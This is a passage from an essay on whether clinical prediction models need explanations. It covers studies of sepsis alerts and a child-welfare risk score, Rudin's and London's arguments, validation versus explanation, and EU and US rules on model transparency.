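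The researchers drew on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an anthropologist. They report that staff may have trusted the network too much at first and then adjusted. The study is evidence that a hospital can get an unexplained model into daily use. It is weaker evidence that the model was safe or that explanations would have added nothing, because the team was describing its own system, the trial of its effect on patients was still under way, and nobody tried a version with explanations.

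### Starred features in TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis model, does come with an explanation. Its page in the patient record lists the measurements that the model used, with stars next to the most important ones. To choose which to star, the software replaces each value in turn with the population average and ranks the measurements by how much the predicted risk changes. This is a local post hoc explanation, and like permutation importance, it can understate the importance of measurements that carry overlapping information. The ranking uses only the size of the change, so a star can mark a value that lowered the predicted risk.

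In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS at a community hospital for at least six months. The clinicians had little time to explore features such as the importance measures. They did not think understanding the model's logic in an individual case would change their decisions. Some believed, wrongly, that TREWS only checked whether measurements exceeded fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done.

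Clinicians trusted the model because they had seen how it behaved with different patients, because colleagues or department heads had recommended it, and because they could question the people who built it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own.

This seems to contradict the Toronto interviews, in which Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians wanted to see which features a model used. But the Toronto clinicians were imagining a system that had just surprised them, while the TREWS users had months of experience and could check most alerts at the bedside. At the clinicians' request, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, even if the risk was already high. The alerts came somewhat later as a result, but doctors could verify them by examining the patient.

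Clinicians can't check a *C. difficile* score this way, because a patient flagged five days before the infection usually has no visible signs of it. An explanation might matter more in that case. However, when Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act on TREWS before symptoms appeared, the suggestions included evidence from a clinical trial and seeing for themselves that an alert they had dismissed was right.

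Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of TREWS's 31,591 alerts, whereas users of most systems respond to between 6% and 45%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. Alerts from the Michigan *C. difficile* model were correct far less often in its silent run, and people have less reason to read alerts that are nearly always false.

These figures show that clinicians answered the alerts, but they don't show whether clinicians looked at the stars. The interviews come from a single hospital where the system was popular. The doctors' ratings in Nagendran's experiment also suggest that people may misjudge what influences them, so the stars could have affected TREWS users more or less than they realised.

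### How call workers overrode wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experts respond to wrong scores on the job. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted chance of removal is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

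For part of the first 17 months, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some families' scores were wrong, most of them only slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Before its introduction they investigated 58% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they did not follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried the label on screen, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported their choices, since more than half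 of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

This does not prove that the workers recognised the scores as wrong, because a worker who hears an alarming call may decide to investigate regardless of the score. The workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Overestimated cases showed a clear difference only at the top of the scale, and the workers still investigated more than half of the cases mistakenly labelled mandatory.

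The workers could correct the errors because they had heard the call and could open the county's own records, which still contained the family history that the model had lost. They had also learnt to read those records before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment also had other information about each patient, but most of them were less practised at reading the X-rays.

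The hotline's tool displayed a score without reasons or input values. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or hurt. A worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" for a family she knew to have several might have discovered the fault. Or she might have trusted the summary, not opened the records, and missed a child at risk.

Both possibilities apply to the live *C. difficile* data, in which some drug histories differed from the stored versions. A display that shows "no recent antibiotic" is most useful when the doctor can compare it with the original drug record beside it. If she has to open another screen, she will probably accept the summary without checking.

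### Testing explanations on live alerts

Tang and colleagues could not randomise their programme by patient or by ward, because one patient's infection affects the risk of others and staff move between wards, carrying new habits with them. A trial of explanations alone would be easier because its main outcome could be what the pharmacist does. The software could show reasons for a random half of the flagged patients and only the flag for the rest. It would log whether the pharmacist opened the reasons, how long she spent on them, whether she called the ward, and whether the prescription changed.

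Such a trial would not need to be very large. Suppose a flag without reasons leads to a changed prescription in 20% of cases and a flag with reasons in 25%. With the 2,151 flagged stays the ten Michigan units had in a year, the hospital would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat less because each pharmacist handles many patients. Pharmacists might also learn from the explained cases what to look for in the unexplained ones, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are.

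More changed prescriptions would not be enough to show that the explanations helped, because some flags are based on faulty data and staff should reject those. A hospital could test whether explanations help staff do this without inserting false scores into real care, which would be unethical. Ötles and colleagues recalculated the Michigan scores from cleaned-up records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did the same for the hotline. A hospital could recalculate its scores every month, pick out the flags that faulty data had caused, and check whether pharmacists who saw the reasons had dismissed more of them than those who did not.

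## Whether high-stakes use requires an explanation

Even if a trial like that found that showing reasons makes no difference to what pharmacists do, the hospital could still need to explain its model, because developers have to find its faults and patients may have a right to know why staff treated them as they did. An explanation describes how the model reached its output, whereas a justification gives good reasons for the decision that followed. The Duke nurses had no explanation of the scores, but they found justifications in patients' charts.

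### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, which supply their own explanations, instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. Her reasons are that no post hoc explanation can fully match the model it describes and that a readable model is usually just as accurate.

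She argues first that every explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and the hospital would not need the original. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on 10% of patients misdescribes it for at least those patients, and a doctor can't tell whether a given patient is one of them.

A model that closely imitates another model's predictions may still give a false account of how that model works. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Its model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's description of COMPAS was wrong, though COMPAS could still be unfair.

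One objection is that all explanations simplify. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, reports a comparison with the ideal gas law, which helps people understand real gases even though it ignores much of their behavior. The comparison is limited because engineers know to stop using the gas law at high pressure, but nobody tells doctors when to stop relying on a SHAP chart.

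Another objection is that Rudin defines an explanation too narrowly, as a second model meant to copy most of what the first does. A statement about one prediction can be true without copying the model. In the earlier example, "without the antibiotic, the model would have given this patient 3% instead of 9%" is exactly true of the black box. It follows from Rudin's logic that a short account of a complicated model must be incomplete, but not that it must be false.

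Rudin argues that counterfactual explanations don't help people account for what the model leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A doctor has the same problem if a patient mentions a course of antibiotics at another hospital. Before adjusting the score, the doctor needs to know whether the model has already counted the antibiotics, which is possible to check in a readable model.

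The claim about accuracy holds fairly well for tables of hospital data, but less well when a network can use the whole sequence of events in a record. Rudin adds that comparing models on a fixed dataset misses part of the benefit of readable models, because people who can read a model also find faults in its data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included accounts of cables from the 1890s. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

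She concedes that readable models take more work. Someone who knows the field has to help design them, finding the best small model is a hard computing problem, and many organisations have no analysts who can do it. There is also little money in them. Rudin's example is a rule list that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who fits one of these descriptions:

- Male and aged 18 to 20.
- Aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences.
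- More than three earlier offences, at any age.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list makes about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Nobody could charge much for the list. Staff are also much less likely to miscalculate it. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

Rudin's proposals for regulators are milder than her paper's title suggests. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both would allow a liver-cancer network that clearly outperformed every interpretable model.

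The ban would need a definition of "equally well" that doesn't rely on statistical significance. With hundreds of thousands of patients, even a trivial difference in AUC can be significant, while a study of a few dozen can miss one that matters. A black box would therefore be more likely to pass if it were tested on a large dataset, whatever its benefit to patients. A regulator would have to decide beforehand how much accuracy is worth giving up for an interpretable model, and this probably depends on the decision, since missing a cancer does more harm than sending a pharmacist to the wrong chart.

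### London's comparison with other medical knowledge

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has never met the standard that critics of black boxes demand. *“Just” accuracy?*, a reply to him, quotes his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists still don't fully know why lithium works. Doctors use these drugs because there is good evidence that the drugs help. On this view, a hospital should likewise judge a model by how accurate it has proved to be.

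Medical history also gives some reason to distrust a good explanation. For many years, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because of a theory about how cancer spreads. The theory made sense to them, but trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because doctors knew what substance they were giving when they prescribed aspirin, even though nobody knew how the body responded to it, while a hospital using a black box doesn't know what the model is responding to. An aspirin tablet contains the same thing in Michigan and in Boston, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital codes its drugs and orders its tests. Evidence about a model from one hospital therefore transfers less well to another, or to the same hospital a few years later. London's supporters can accept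 this and ask for more frequent testing on local patients.

They would then have to accept that their own standard, the one used for drugs, is demanding. Drug trials measure whether patients get better, while an AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. The Michigan programme did measure infections, but its results did not show that it had prevented any. A hospital that held its risk models to this standard would have to switch off most of them, whether or not they were readable.

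*“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness demands explainability when a model helps to allocate medical resources. Suppose a ward has one free isolation room and two patients who need it. The patient who doesn't get it could reasonably ask what rule the hospital applied, and telling her that the model is accurate on average wouldn't answer her question.

Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare is probably overstated. According to HealthExec, they nonetheless recommend interpretable models where fair procedure matters, even if those models are less accurate, as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". In these cases an explanation added afterwards would not be enough, because the patient wants to know the rule that actually decided her case, and a plausible answer that misstated it would be worse than none.

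### Validation instead of explanation

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a conclusion similar to London's through a different argument. They hold that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about a single patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead.

Much of the evidence for their first claim has come up already. Different methods give different reasons for the same prediction, and heat maps that accurately exposed a biased model did little to protect clinicians from it. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that users find it hard not to read an explanation causally. Listed factors that match a doctor's beliefs may then reinforce a mistake, while factors that don't may lead her to dismiss a good model. *To explain or not to explain?* also warns that explanations may make wrong predictions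 harder to recognise.

These arguments are mostly against post hoc methods, so Rudin could agree with nearly all of them. The weights of a logistic regression correctly explain a single score, but even a correct explanation can't justify the decision by itself. It shows that the model added up its weights properly, but the alert may still be false, as 37 in 38 are.

The claim that validation should be the main reason to trust a model is easier to attack. Validation measures how a model did on past patients, so good results from last year won't show the doctor that the data feed has lost this morning's antibiotic order. Defenders of validation can reply that the hospital should show her the data and warn her when some are missing, which doesn't require explaining the model. This works for a model with five inputs, but with 8,070 she needs to know which entries to check, and a list of attributions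 is one way to choose them. The list doesn't have to be perfect, since a wrong item only makes her check an entry she didn't need to.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* calls for validation and also for impact studies, which examine how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together. Impact studies could also settle whether a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand does more good than a more accurate one that they misuse. The experiments so far have not settled this question.

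### Finding errors and contesting decisions

People who defend explanations often have developers in mind rather than doctors at the bedside. A developer looking for faults can test what an explanation suggests instead of having to trust it. One of Rudin's examples supports this use better than it supports her own argument. Researchers noticed that a neural network reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin says that an interpretable model would have made this obvious, and so would "even an explainable model". She therefore accepts that an imperfect explanation can expose a fault, though such an explanation can't show that no other faults remain.

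Another reason for wanting explanations is contestability, which means that the person affected by a decision, or someone acting for her, can dispute it and get it changed when it is wrong. In a hypothetical case, a nursing home refuses a patient because her discharge papers list a high risk of *C. difficile*. The hospital reruns its black-box model without the infection recorded last year, and her score falls below the high-risk threshold. She says she never had that infection, and the laboratory finds that the sample belonged to someone else. The explanation was incomplete, but it identified the entry she needed to dispute.

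It would have been useless if nobody had told her about the score, or if the hospital had no way to correct it. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients who want to contest an AI diagnosis need information about the data the system used, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between it and the staff. Only some of this information explains the output. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), they argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

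Record-keeping also matters because a hospital may retrain its model after a patient goes home, and rerunning the current version may then give her the wrong reason for the earlier decision. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, defines accountability as being able to trace every decision to a specific version of the model.

Patients may also want reasons for a decision they don't dispute. An earlier infection and a new course of antibiotics can justify moving a woman to an isolation room, but staff would be dishonest to tell her that these explain her risk score unless they know that they do. If the score is the only reason for the move, an honest answer has to include how often such alerts are right.

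### A new testing policy and an unread weight

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote suggests a practical way to decide between these positions. He argues that a model's opacity is a problem if it gets in the way of either making sure the model works on new patients or helping clinicians make good decisions with it. Two invented cases show how much readability, validation and explanation each contribute.

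In the first, a hospital has a black-box model for *C. difficile* risk that did well in a live test on the hospital's own patients. The model assigns a higher risk to patients on laxatives, partly because doctors used to test them more often. The laboratory then stops accepting samples from anyone who took a laxative in the past two days. The table gives the counts for a year.

| | Patients | Positive tests the model expects | Positive tests under the old policy | Positive tests under the new policy |
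|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a laxative | 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Not on a laxative | 8,000 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 140 | 140 | 100 |

The old test results were accurate, but they no longer apply. A committee that tracks only the total would see 25 positive tests after three months, when the model predicted 35. Chance would produce a shortfall that large about one time in 20, so the committee might well wait. If it tracked patients on laxatives separately, it would see 5 positive tests instead of the predicted 15, a shortfall that chance would produce about three times in a thousand.

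It will do that only if somebody knows that the model responds to laxatives. If the model were readable, a reviewer could look up its weight for laxatives on the day the laboratory announced its policy, before the scores misled anyone. A global post hoc explanation of the black box would probably suggest the same thing, and the committee could check that against the counts.

Those who put validation first would say, correctly, that the hospital should have retested the model because nobody had tested it under the new policy. But someone still has to realise that a laboratory rule affects a risk model. Retesting is also difficult because the outcome changed along with the policy. The 40 missing positives could be patients who carried the bacterium harmlessly, or infections that the laboratory no longer finds. Someone has to read the charts to tell which, because neither the AUC nor the weight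 for laxatives can distinguish them.

The second case is a logistic regression with 400 weights. One of them subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds if the patient has no drug history on file. In the training data, most such patients were healthy people who had come in for planned surgery. But patients transferred from other hospitals also arrive with no drug history, and many of them have just had antibiotics. The weight lowers a typical transferred patient's predicted risk from 4%, which is correct, to 1.8%, which is too low to trigger an alert.

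This model meets Rudin's standard, and anyone who looked at the weight with transferred patients in mind would see the danger. But nobody looks, because the daily display lists only factors that raise the score, and staff have no reason to open it for a patient without an alert. Contestability doesn't help either, because the patient never learns that the model didn't flag her.

A routine check of the model's predictions by type of admission would find the fault without anyone reading the weights. Among 500 transferred patients, the model would predict 9 infections and the hospital would record 20. So an interpretable model gives no protection unless somebody has the job of reading it, and reading it doesn't replace testing it on separate groups of patients. Readability does make the repair quicker, because once the check has shown a problem with transferred patients, the developers can find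 the weight responsible in an afternoon.

### What European law asks for

Lawmakers have mostly asked for information that people can understand, and have been less clear about whether it must be faithful to the model. *The Right to Explanation in AI* notes that many countries have written a right to explanation into law, but that there is no agreed definition of an explanation and the rules vary on who should receive one and why.

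The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A *C. difficile* alert usually falls outside this rule because a doctor or pharmacist decides what to do about it. Where the rule does apply, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* cites an interpretation in which this information covers the choices behind the model, how the developers collected the data, which features they considered and what effects they expected. That interpretation doesn't require a causal account.

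For fully automated decisions, EU law seems to require an explanation that is both faithful and understandable. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A convincing account of some other procedure would not satisfy this requirement. The explanation must also be intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The ruling makes it harder to maintain Rudin's earlier doubt that the GDPR requires explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful.

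The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for high-risk systems. These systems include medical-device software that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, which would probably cover a commercial *C. difficile* model. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Neither article requires a faithful account of each prediction, although a doctor can hardly interpret a score correctly if the display misstates the reasons for it.

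Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to a separate list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare services, but not medical devices in general. A person refused a healthcare service by a public authority could therefore have this right, while an inpatient flagged by a ward model would not. Even where the right applies, the hospital or authority has to explain its decision and the model's part in it, which it could do without describing how the model calculated the score. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a hospital has to check the amended text for the duties and dates that apply to its software.

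### What US law asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's 2022 guidance advised developers to describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language.

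Read literally, the condition requires a faithful explanation, because a doctor can't review the basis of a recommendation if the software shows her a different basis. A general description of the method wouldn't let her review the recommendation for a particular patient. But the condition only determines whether software is exempt from regulation as a device. A developer can still sell a black box that fails the condition as a medical device if it meets FDA's requirements.

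Another federal rule, known as HTI-1, dealt directly with information about predictive models, but most of those provisions are about to be removed. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements* (2026) cites a survey in which 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024. HTI-1, issued that year, required developers of certified software to provide "source attributes", a set of facts about each predictive tool they supplied.

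HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the information covered, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the uses it was unsuited to, the data used to train and test it, and whether it used demographic or social data. Users had to be able to access a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

The rule had gaps. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that developers did not have to supply this information for other parties' tools that they did not offer as part of their own product, even if the results appeared in their software. The rule did not help a hospital that built its own *C. difficile* model, as Michigan did. Developers could also let only a small set of users, chosen by the hospital, see the information, so a ward doctor might never have seen it.

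The source attributes also did not include reasons for individual predictions. A vendor could truthfully complete every field for a neural network that nobody could explain, much as Duke did with its one-page sheet for Sepsis Watch. The rule helped people judge whether a model had been properly tested and whether it suited their patients.

In October 2026 ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements remain in force until December 28, 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage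 with the information.

That is believable, given how few Michigan doctors could remember what their alerts said. But the information may matter most to the committee that approves a model, and the committee has to read it only once. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. For now, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor trained and tested a model will have to ask for that information in the contract.
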